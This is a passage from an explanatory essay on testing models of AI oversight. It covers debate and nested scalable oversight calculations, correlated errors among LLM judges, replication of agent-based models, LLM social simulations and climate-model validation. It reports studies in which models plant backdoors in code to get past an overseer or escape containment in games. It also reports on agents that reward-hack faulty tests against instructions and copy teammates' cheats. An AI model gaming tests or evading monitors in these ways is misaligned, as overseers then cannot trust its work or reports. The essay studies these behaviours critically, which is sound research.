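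The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues bears on the second claim, but its conditions have to be checked by observation. It guarantees that Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions if she has the required knowledge on all but a fraction 0.01/S^(d+1) of them and the stability condition holds on all but the same fraction. With the majority arguments described earlier, where S is 5/3 and d is 6, each condition has to hold for about 99.97% of questions. Nobody has measured how often either condition holds for any kind of research question. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety case from their sketch today.

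According to the theory, if Alice cannot find stable arguments that she knows to be true, her average score should fall below a known threshold, so the company could notice this failure by monitoring her score during training. But the score is ultimately based on the human judge's rulings, so if Alice learned to exploit a bias in those rulings, her score would rise instead. To catch that, the company would have to include questions whose answers it had established some other way, and count how often the judges got them wrong.

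## Chains of weaker models overseeing stronger ones

A weak judge may be unable to supervise a very strong model, even with the help of a debate. One proposal is to have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and calculates how often it would work. For chains ending in a model 400 rating points above the first overseer, the calculated success rate is 51.7% when the oversight is a debate and 13.5% when it is the party game Mafia.

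### Ratings and the curve

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. They borrow the Elo system from chess, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the other model's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or 91%.

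Every model has a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. It also has two domain ratings for each oversight game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent. Engels and colleagues propose a three-part curve linking general ability to domain ratings. The curve starts flat because models below some level of general ability can't play the game properly. It then rises in a straight line and flattens again once models play as well as the game allows.

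### One chain worked out

The general gap is the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the strongest model in the chain. The domain gap is the strongest model's rating as an opponent minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. Suppose that both curves have a slope of 1, so that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and that the chain divides the general gap into n equal steps. At every step, the opponent's domain rating then exceeds the overseer's by

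domain gap − general gap + (general gap)/n.

The chain works only if every step does, so the formula multiplies the n probabilities together.

With a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0, the two players are level in a single step, and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer has a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time, the highest rate for any number of steps. With three steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed together only 56% of the time. With ten steps, the overall rate falls to 31%.

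The second step helps because this game heavily favours overseers. The strongest model has 400 more points of general ability than the first overseer, yet the two are evenly matched in the game. Against an opponent of its own general ability, the overseer would win 91% of the time. If the game favoured neither side at equal general ability, the domain gap would also be 400, and a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when the game favours neither side.

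### What each stage could have refuted

Engels and colleagues write that they "validate" their framework with a counting game. Players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs that played the game against one another, and the ratings followed the three-part curve.

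The two flat parts of the curve were almost certain in advance, because programs that break the rules lose and no program can improve on perfect play. The middle was a harder test of the hypothesis, since skill might have been unrelated to general ability or might have jumped as soon as a model found the winning strategy. Instead, skill rose roughly linearly with general ability, with some outliers that Engels and colleagues attribute to flaws in the Arena ratings. They may be right, but no result can count against the curve if researchers can blame every outlier on the ratings.

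*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* then tests up to 14 language models in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a fault that the other model has planted in a program, and in Wargames it tries to contain an AI system at a fictional company. A blog post of the same name describes these games as validating the curve too.

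Each game was fitted with whichever of four shapes did best on a statistical criterion: a straight line, a line with a flat part at the bottom, one with a flat part at the top, or one with both. All four are versions of the same curve, so the choice between them could not refute it. Finding no relation between general ability and skill could have refuted it. Debaters did not improve with general ability, but the framework accommodates this as a slope of zero. The same model seems to have argued both sides of each debate. If so, extra persuasiveness would help the honest debater as much as the dishonest one.

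The matches are evidence about single steps between these models. But fitting lines to the match results is calibration. A held-out test would have required predicting the results of models left out of the fit.

Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps of oversight, never a full chain, and they list this as a limitation. They calculated the headline rates by putting the fitted lines into the product formula and choosing the number of steps that gave the highest result.

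| Game | Calculated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The games could not have shown the product formula to be wrong, because no game had a second step. This is easy to miss because the abstract of the conference version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* introduces the four rates with "we find". *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a later paper on detecting deception, repeats that success rates fall below 52% without mentioning that these rates are calculated.

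The 51.7% figure for Debate also looks better than it is, because it is barely above chance. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

### Lines beyond the data

The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, which is narrower than a gap of 400. Even if the weakest model were the first overseer, the chain would end 126 points above the strongest. In the blog post, Engels and colleagues also consider a gap of about 1,000, where they say success falls to nearly zero, although in the paper Debate settles near 50%.

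For these calculations, they assume that the lines never flatten, though their own curve has a flat top. Suppose the overseers in the worked example have already reached that flat top. The second overseer is then no better than the first, so the second step succeeds 50% of the time instead of 76%. The chain succeeds 38% of the time, and a single step is better.

The 10.0% figure could also be too low. In Backdoor Code, more capable models more often planted a fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to spot. Once nearly all attempts work, stronger models can improve little more in this way, so a line that keeps rising would exaggerate the danger they pose.

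AI companies have since released much stronger models, so researchers could now keep the 2025 lines unchanged, use them to predict how the new models will do against one another, and then run the matches.

### Games and real oversight

The four calculated rates range from 9% to 52%, and nobody knows which game a company's real checks would most resemble. In Wargames, a third language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events and decides who won. A win for the overseer therefore means that Gemini rated its plan more convincing, and no computer system was at risk. Engels and colleagues also got their models to act deceptively by instructing them to, and suggest that training models to do so would be more realistic.

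General ability may not predict how well a model monitors in practice. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors and measured how far each fell short of the best performance its evidence allowed. Xu detected no link between this shortfall and general capability, though only a strong link would have been detectable with nine models. Telling the monitors what to check removed more than half of the shortfall. If this holds more widely, a company might gain more from improving its monitors' instructions than from adding another model to the chain.

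### From overseen model to overseer

In all four games, the overseer faces a hostile model. Winning means the overseer has stopped that model, but the formula then uses a model of the same strength as the trusted overseer at the next step. Something, presumably more training, has to make the model trustworthy first, and the formula has no term for whether this works.

Let t be the probability that an intermediate model that passes the first step is trustworthy, and suppose that an untrustworthy overseer always fails. The two-step chain in the example then succeeds with probability 0.58t, which beats the single step's 50% only if t is above about 87%.

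Researchers have tested a related kind of chain, in which each model trains the next. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. On chess puzzles, training through intermediate models worked better than having the weakest model train the strongest directly. Intermediate models helped only slightly on language tasks, and not at all in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

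Newer results are also mixed. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a chain from a very small model to one more than twenty times its size raised the final score on strategy games only from 38.1 to 39.1. When the researchers filtered out answers the weaker model had probably gotten wrong, the chain raised the score from 44.1 to 48.2. But in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which used a different training method, every chain did slightly worse than direct training by the smallest model, for example 76.8% against 77.7%.

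These chains pass on skill, and no model in them was trying to resist its supervisor. Errors can also pass from weaker models to stronger ones. Burns and colleagues found that students copied some of their supervisors' errors, although larger students copied fewer. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) addresses trust more directly. It reports that adding an intermediate model consistently but only partly reduced a measure of how far the strong model deceived the weak one.

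A direct test would run both steps. The first overseer would approve or reject intermediate models, including some that researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy, and the approved models would then oversee the strongest model. If the chain's success rate differed greatly from the product of the two single-step rates, that would count against the formula.

### When steps succeed or fail together

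The product formula also assumes that the steps are independent. If they are correlated, the formula from the two-reviewer example applies, with successes in place of misses, so two steps that each succeed with probability p both succeed with probability p² + ρp(1−p). A positive correlation therefore makes the whole chain more likely to succeed. One failure is enough to break the chain, so fewer attempts fail when failures coincide than when they fall on separate attempts.

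The opposite is true when two overseers back each other up by checking the same work, because one only has to catch what the other misses. The table uses the same 76% success rate for both arrangements.

| Correlation | Chain, where both must succeed | Backup, where one must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 85% |
| 1 | 76% | 76% |

A correlation of 0.5 moves each figure by nine percentage points. For the backup arrangement, this raises the failure rate from 6% to 15%.

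The table holds each step's success rate fixed. If the intermediate model still has a hidden flaw when it becomes the overseer, the second step succeeds less than 76% of the time, and the chain does worse than the product formula predicts.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement must arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and similar designs.

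Accurate models agree often just by being right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that corrects for this. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

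Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. In training, student models gained more from weak supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. These results are correlational, and the similarity measure covers only multiple-choice answers.

Two tests from 2026 measured what shared errors cost a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

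n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, while the real panel was correct 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member (71.8%). This is a good use of a simulation that assumes independence, because comparing it with real votes showed that the assumption was false. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items may be ambiguous sentences on which the judges agreed with a minority of people.

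Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well newer models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At these rates, a second judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

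That correlation may be somewhat too high. If a few of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, even perfect judges will appear to make the same mistakes, and this matters most when judges make few mistakes of their own. The researchers found that random labelling errors hardly changed their estimate for ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong on over a third of the items. But nobody in these tests was trying to fool the judges. A hostile model would succeed most where the judges' mistakes overlap, so benchmark questions may understate the problem for oversight.

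Weaker and stronger models shared far fewer errors. The average correlation between a frontier judge's errors and a weaker judge's was only 0.07, though their error rates differed so much that it could not have exceeded about 0.5. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-company panel had an effective number of only 1.4 but was more accurate, at 93.3%.

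## Agent-based models: replication, purpose, and language models as simulated people

The formula for a chain of overseers multiplies a few probabilities together, but a short formula is rarely enough when hundreds of reviewers, companies or AI systems react to one another. Researchers often build an agent-based model instead, which is a program in which many simulated individuals, called agents, each follow their own rules while the researcher records what happens to the whole population. These agents need not involve any AI, and each is often just a few numbers and an if-then rule. Social scientists have built such models since the early 1970s and have long argued about how to test them.

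### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known example in 1971. Households from two groups live on a board with some empty squares. If too few of a household's neighbours belong to its own group, it moves to an empty square where enough of them do. Suppose every household is content when at least three of its eight neighbours belong to its own group, even if the other five do not.

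If the groups are equally large and scattered at random, a household with eight neighbours has two or fewer of its own kind with probability (1 + 8 + 28)/256, so about 14% of households want to move at first. Each departure takes a like neighbour away from households that stay, some of which had exactly three and now move too. Their moves can make others leave for the same reason, and the groups can end up far more separated than any household required.

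Schelling showed that mild preferences could produce strong segregation, but not that they had produced it in any particular city. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that agent-based models give sufficient explanations but not necessary ones, because several mechanisms can produce the same outcome. They object that Schelling's model disregards structural racism, white flight and redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. They also write that the model seemed to trace segregation to an innate mutual dislike. That criticism is a little unfair, because the model's households will accept being outnumbered five to three.

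Their main objection is right, though. A city would be about as likely to look segregated on a map if lenders caused the segregation as if residents' mild preferences did, so the map favours neither explanation. Surveys of which neighbourhoods people would accept, and records of who was refused a mortgage, could favour one over the other.

### Reproducing a model's results

Even the modest claim that certain rules produce a certain pattern can be wrong. Other people can check it by writing the program again or by trying to get the same results from a different program. This takes real effort, and attempts sometimes fail to reproduce the original results.

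In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues tried to reproduce Robert Axelrod's model of culture with Sugarscape, a much larger program. Axelrod's agents are villages on a square grid. Each village has five cultural attributes, such as style of dress, with 15 possible values each. At every step the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If both villages have the same value for that attribute, the first village copies the neighbour's value for another attribute on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore influence each other more often. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, and the researcher counts the cultural regions that remain.

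Axtell and Joshua Epstein put Axelrod's rule into Sugarscape, which they had built, and switched off its other features. The two programs' results were statistically indistinguishable in 11 of 12 comparisons. Five of those matches were easy, because both programs left a single culture on average. In the twelfth comparison, on a grid of 20 by 20 villages, Axelrod's program left an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape left 9.23.

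The team traced the mismatch to a difference they had noticed but judged too small to remove. Sugarscape gave every village one turn per cycle, in random order, while Axelrod's program picked a village at random for each turn. In 400 random draws from 400 villages, about 37% of villages get no turn and about 26% get more than one. The mismatch disappeared once Sugarscape also picked villages at random for each turn.

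Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards for agreement between two models. The models can produce identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions, or the same relationship, such as a number of regions that rises and then falls as the grid grows. Sugarscape met the third standard even before the correction, and the rise and fall was the result that Axelrod cared about most. The team also points out that a standard statistical test assumes two models agree unless the data show otherwise, so a researcher who runs fewer simulations is more likely to find agreement.

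The exercise took about 60 hours of work. It also showed that Axelrod's result depended heavily on villages staying in place. When 100 agents could move around Sugarscape's landscape, the average number of surviving cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1.

### Who punishes those who fail to punish?

Another Axelrod model, from 1986, is closer to oversight because it concerns enforcement. Each of its 20 agents has its own levels of boldness and vengefulness. When an agent breaks the norm, it gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Agents that see the violation may punish it, in which case the violator loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Agents with high scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random mutations. Since punishers lose points, vengefulness tends to die out and the norm collapses, much as regulators stop enforcing rules when they gain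 nothing by it.

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a violation and does not punish it. He ran this version five times, for 100 generations each, and the norm held every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent violations if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reimplemented the program and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. They argue that once violations are rare, the few that remain are ones hardly anyone can see, so an agent that fails to punish one is unlikely to be caught. Vengefulness then falls until a bold mutant can break the norm safely. They also showed mathematically that starting conditions make no difference in the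 long run, because mutation can turn any population into any other.

The conclusion also depended on arbitrary settings. In one round, an agent could gain 3 points by breaking the norm but lose as many as 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the points that both sides lose when one agent punishes another for not punishing to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed quickly when they replaced Axelrod's rule for choosing which agents leave copies with an equally reasonable one. Raising the reward for breaking the norm from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because more frequent violations exposed the agents that did not punish. Galan and Izquierdo do not blame Axelrod, who could not have run this many simulations in 1986.

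A later study did not reproduce their figures either. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues also ran the metanorm model 1,000 times, for a million generations each. The norm collapsed in 13% of runs, compared with nearly 70% in the earlier study. With this many runs, chance would shift each figure by only about three percentage points either way.

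They attribute the gap to how each program handles a tie among all 20 agents, which happens when nobody breaks the norm. Read literally, Axelrod's rules then copy every agent twice, and he never said how to bring the population back to 20. Galan and Izquierdo's program discarded half the copies at random, which let vengefulness drift far by chance. Mahmoud and colleagues copied each agent once. Galan and Izquierdo had warned in a footnote that how ties are handled could significantly change the long-term results.

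The tie rule does not correspond to any fact about human societies, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often real norms collapse. The replications are still useful because they showed that Axelrod's assumptions do not imply his conclusion over long periods.

### CovidSim

Replication became a public issue in 2020. The British government had relied partly on CovidSim, an epidemic model built by Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London. Its results suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die without measures against COVID-19. People have cited the model as one of the main reasons for the lockdown, according to the University of Cambridge. The group did not publish its code straight away.

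Codecheck, a service that reruns the calculations behind scientific papers, reproduced the key findings of the March 2020 report. Its reviewer, Stephen Eglen, ran a reimplementation of CovidSim and compared the output with Ferguson's values. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* adds that the program gives the same output on Linux, Mac and Windows when the random seeds and the number of processing threads are fixed. But Eglen did not review the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge points out.

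Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, varied the program's inputs and found that 19 of the 940 had the greatest effect on its projections. The program magnified uncertainty in those 19 by up to 300% in its output. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), half of the overall variation came from three inputs: the disease's latency period, the delay before an infected person self-isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The last two describe behavior that government policy can change.

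The model also fit the validation data poorly, and Edeling and colleagues conclude that researchers need to examine its structure and scenarios as well as its inputs. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, however, reports that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well with a higher initial R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. A modest error in R0 has a large effect because it compounds. With an R0 of 3 instead of 2.4, the tenth round of infections is about nine times as large, as long as few people are immune and nobody changes their behaviour.

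That is a plausible account of what went wrong, but the researchers found the better R0 after the epidemic had happened. This calibration doesn't show that anyone could have made the good forecast in March 2020. The figure of half a million deaths was for an epidemic with no measures against it. There were measures, so nobody can compare the figure with an outcome.

### One pattern, many sets of rules

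Models of how opinions spread raise the same difficulty as Schelling's. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, list several mechanisms that can each split a simulated population into opposing camps. Agents may seek out others like themselves, move away from people they disagree with, or more readily accept arguments that fit what they already think. Reproducing a split is therefore weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms.

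The choice between them still matters for policy. Banisch and Shamon cite simulations in which personalised online feeds have completely different effects depending on whether agents exchange arguments or move away from their opponents' views. A government that chose a model only because it produced polarisation could get the wrong advice about feeds.

The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues (2005) proposed a remedy, pattern-oriented modelling, in which a model has to reproduce several observed patterns at once. Preferably the patterns are at different levels, such as the behaviour of individual animals and the structure of the whole population. Each pattern may be easy to match on its own, but matching all of them is harder. If each of three unrelated patterns rules out 70% of 100 candidate sets of rules, about 30 sets match any one pattern, but only about 3 match all three.

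The level at which a model is validated matters. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2016) reports that a model of litchi growers in northern Thailand represented their aggregate behaviour reasonably well but their individual behaviour badly. Checking only the totals would have missed the poor fit to individuals. The model's builders also used the same data for calibration and validation, a fault that Zhang and Vorobeychik found in several of the 43 models they reviewed.

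Banisch and Shamon tested their own model at both levels, using a survey experiment about six technologies for generating electricity. In the model, an agent's opinion is the balance of the arguments it holds for and against a technology. Biased processing means that agents more readily adopt arguments that agree with their current opinion. The researchers recorded how participants' opinions changed after receiving arguments, and used these changes to estimate the strength of the bias in individuals.

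They then simulated whole populations of agents and looked for the settings that reproduced the spread of opinions in the survey. In the close matches, the bias was moderate and agents were influenced about equally by their peers and by random arguments from outside. The strength of bias in these populations was compatible with the estimate from individuals.

This is much better than matching one pattern, because the two estimates could have disagreed. It still falls short of a held-out test, because both estimates came from the same survey and the researchers adjusted the amount of outside information to fit the opinions. They could test the model further by fixing all the settings and predicting the spread of opinions about a seventh technology before surveying anyone about it.

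Models of reviewers need this kind of test as well. Yu and colleagues recorded a rise in approvals, which growing carelessness and improving code would explain equally well. Both explanations would be much harder to fit if a model also had to reproduce how often the same reviewers caught planted faults.

### What a model is for

In *Different Modelling Purposes* (2019), Bruce Edmonds and colleagues distinguish seven purposes for a simulation model and ask modellers to state which one they intend. A model that serves one purpose does not necessarily serve another. Four of the seven come up most often in work on oversight.

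| Purpose | What the modeller claims | Check it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model anticipates data that nobody has yet | Compare forecasts with what then happens, preferably several times |
| Explanation | These mechanisms could have produced this observed outcome | Justify the mechanisms, compare the output with data on the case, and see whether small changes ruin the match |
| Theoretical exposition | These mechanisms generally have these consequences | Look for bugs, replicate the model and explore its settings widely |
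| Illustration | The idea is clear and possible | Give one clear working example, and claim nothing about real cases |

Under this scheme, Schelling's model is a very good illustration. Axelrod's five short runs were enough to illustrate that a metanorm can hold for a while. His conclusion was closer to theoretical exposition, which would have required the longer runs and wider range of settings that Galan and Izquierdo tried. CovidSim's users wanted predictions, which no amount of replication could have supported.

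### Language models in the place of people

Critics of agent-based models have long complained that simple rules represent human decisions poorly. In 2023, researchers began replacing the rules with language models. They give each agent a written description of a person and a memory of past events, and let it talk and act in a simulated world. The agents' behavior can look very lifelike.

However, looking lifelike is a weak test, and Larooij and Törnberg found in their review that many studies used no other. Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately establish operational validity, meaning output accurate enough for the model's purpose. They think language models may make validation harder. It is difficult to explain why a language model produced a particular choice, and its output may reproduce stereotypes of social groups. A simulated society that reproduces a historical event may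 also be repeating what was in the model's training data, which undermines an otherwise good comparison with history.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most favourable case for using language models as simulated people. It cites a test on 70 preregistered experiments with representative samples of Americans, and reports that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects after an adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model. The model predicted each person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

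These results are impressive, and the comparison with people's own consistency is sensible. But Anthis and colleagues also describe failures. In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the opponent gets a bonus of 20. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but language models nearly always chose 19 or 20. A population of such agents would have far too little variety, even if some of its average answers were right.

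Anthis and colleagues recommend using language models for pilot studies and exploration, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding false positives. They list five problems to solve before wider use: too little diversity, bias in portraying particular groups, answers tailored to please the user, inhuman ways of reaching humanlike answers, and poor accuracy in unfamiliar situations. The last is the most serious for AI oversight because many of the situations researchers want to simulate have never happened.

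The survey results also concern people who answer questions alone. In a simulated society, each agent's output becomes another agent's input, so small errors can build up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The paper describes the same strategic character in plain prose, in a bulleted list and in a table. Changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by 1 point.

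This effect could only be found by testing, and a researcher who had used only one format would have mistaken an effect of layout for a finding about cooperation. Ye and colleagues recommend more checking for more ambitious claims. In exploratory work, a researcher should at least show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Claims about why something happens also need checks on memory, interaction rules and measurement, and policy advice needs the most checking. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that agents can pass these checks and still be unrealistic. For example, agents could cooperate 40% of the time under every format while people cooperate 70% of the time.

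Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, judge language-model agents by the purpose they serve. They see high value for serious games and conditional value for exploration. For explanation, they would allow language models only as limited parts of a conventional model whose workings people can inspect. They think present methods do not support precise forecasts. They also warn of "physics washing", in which a carefully built simulated environment lends credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has validated.

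*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society of this sort for AI governance. Language models make monthly decisions for AI developers, funders and a regulator, while 51 groups of consumers follow fixed rules. The researchers compared published benchmarks with ones whose test items stay private. Keeping the items private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction for most benchmarks, but widened it for a few.

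Dave and colleagues call the simulation a hypothesis generator, which is a fair description of its use, and they acknowledge that the way they built the model partly defines the gap. Evidence that language models can imitate survey respondents lends little support to using one to play an investment committee. A better test would follow real benchmarks that switch from public to private items and measure users' satisfaction before and after the switch.

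### Language models as the system of interest

In all of these studies the language model is a stand-in, as it was when GPT-4o played a regulator. Sometimes researchers want to know how language models themselves behave in groups, because companies now use them in teams. If a small change of wording greatly changes the model's behaviour, a simulation that uses the model as a stand-in is unreliable, but in a study of a system that people actually use, the same result is a finding about that system.

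In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

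The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once per round it took part in. Vaid preregistered every experiment and predicted a range for each result, so the results could contradict the hypotheses.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too. Copying doesn't explain all of that difference, because team agents also received a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't receive the sentence. A cleaner experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

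Vaid expected approval to drive the copying, and tested this by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. So approval matters, but most agents copied the cheat without it. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to pass the faulty test, because a teammate's cheat is the only working example of code that does.

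In one experiment that bears directly on oversight, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. A model of oversight that counted only the reviewer's catch rate would have scored this arrangement at over 99%. Warnings from honest agents helped a good deal when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, but when it did, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

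Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because the planted cheater was the only cheating neighbour Vaid assigned. The spread also depended on the task. On the second programming problem used in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

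The choice of model made an even bigger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. About four-fifths of the agents in the study were GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline percentages describe that model much better than AI agents in general. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is still unknown how often one appears in a working team of agents.

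Records of real incidents cannot easily replace such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from one another. Vaid could separate this learning from an existing tendency to cheat by deciding which agents saw a cheat.

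## Climate models: past data, shared code and fitness for a purpose

Climate scientists cannot run an experiment like Vaid's, because they have no second Earth with less carbon dioxide to compare with ours. They rely instead on programs that calculate how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land exchange energy and water. Governments most want to know about warming that is decades away, so they have to decide how far to trust these programs before they can check the predictions. Several disputes about that trust apply directly to models of oversight.

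### Proof and confirmation

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean showing that the model is true, not checking its program. They think this is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in symbolic logic, where nothing outside can affect the result. They give the example of someone who promises to stay at home if it rains, then goes out in the rain because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete, and a model of a natural system is always incomplete in this way.

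Some of a model's inputs are unknown. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through each block of rock, but the blocks are metres or kilometres across and most measurements cover far smaller samples. Modellers also need auxiliary assumptions to get any result. Many geochemists, for instance, assume that minerals and water have reached equilibrium because they lack data on reaction rates. When a prediction fails, either the main theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong. A correct prediction may also come from two wrong assumptions that cancel out, often without anyone being able to tell, and a different model might have made the same prediction.

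Oreskes and colleagues conclude that a successful prediction can confirm a model only partially, by making it more probable. Many successes of different kinds confirm it more than a few similar ones do.

Oreskes and colleagues also had practical reasons for concern. Some hydrologists calibrated a model on one part of their data, compared it with the rest, and called the comparison verification. The fit was usually poor, so they adjusted the model again, which turned the held-out data into more calibration data. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately.

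Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, reply that the impossibility of validation is "hardly news". Statisticians have taught for decades that no test can prove a hypothesis, and that people can only trust it more as it survives further tests. Sornette and colleagues add that scientists seldom need more than approximate answers. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, work well without anyone tracking individual molecules.

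This reply seems right about the word "validation", which in Sargent's sense never required proof. But it does not remove the worry that errors may cancel each other out, or that modellers may adjust a model after every failure and then report the final fit.

### Adequacy for a purpose

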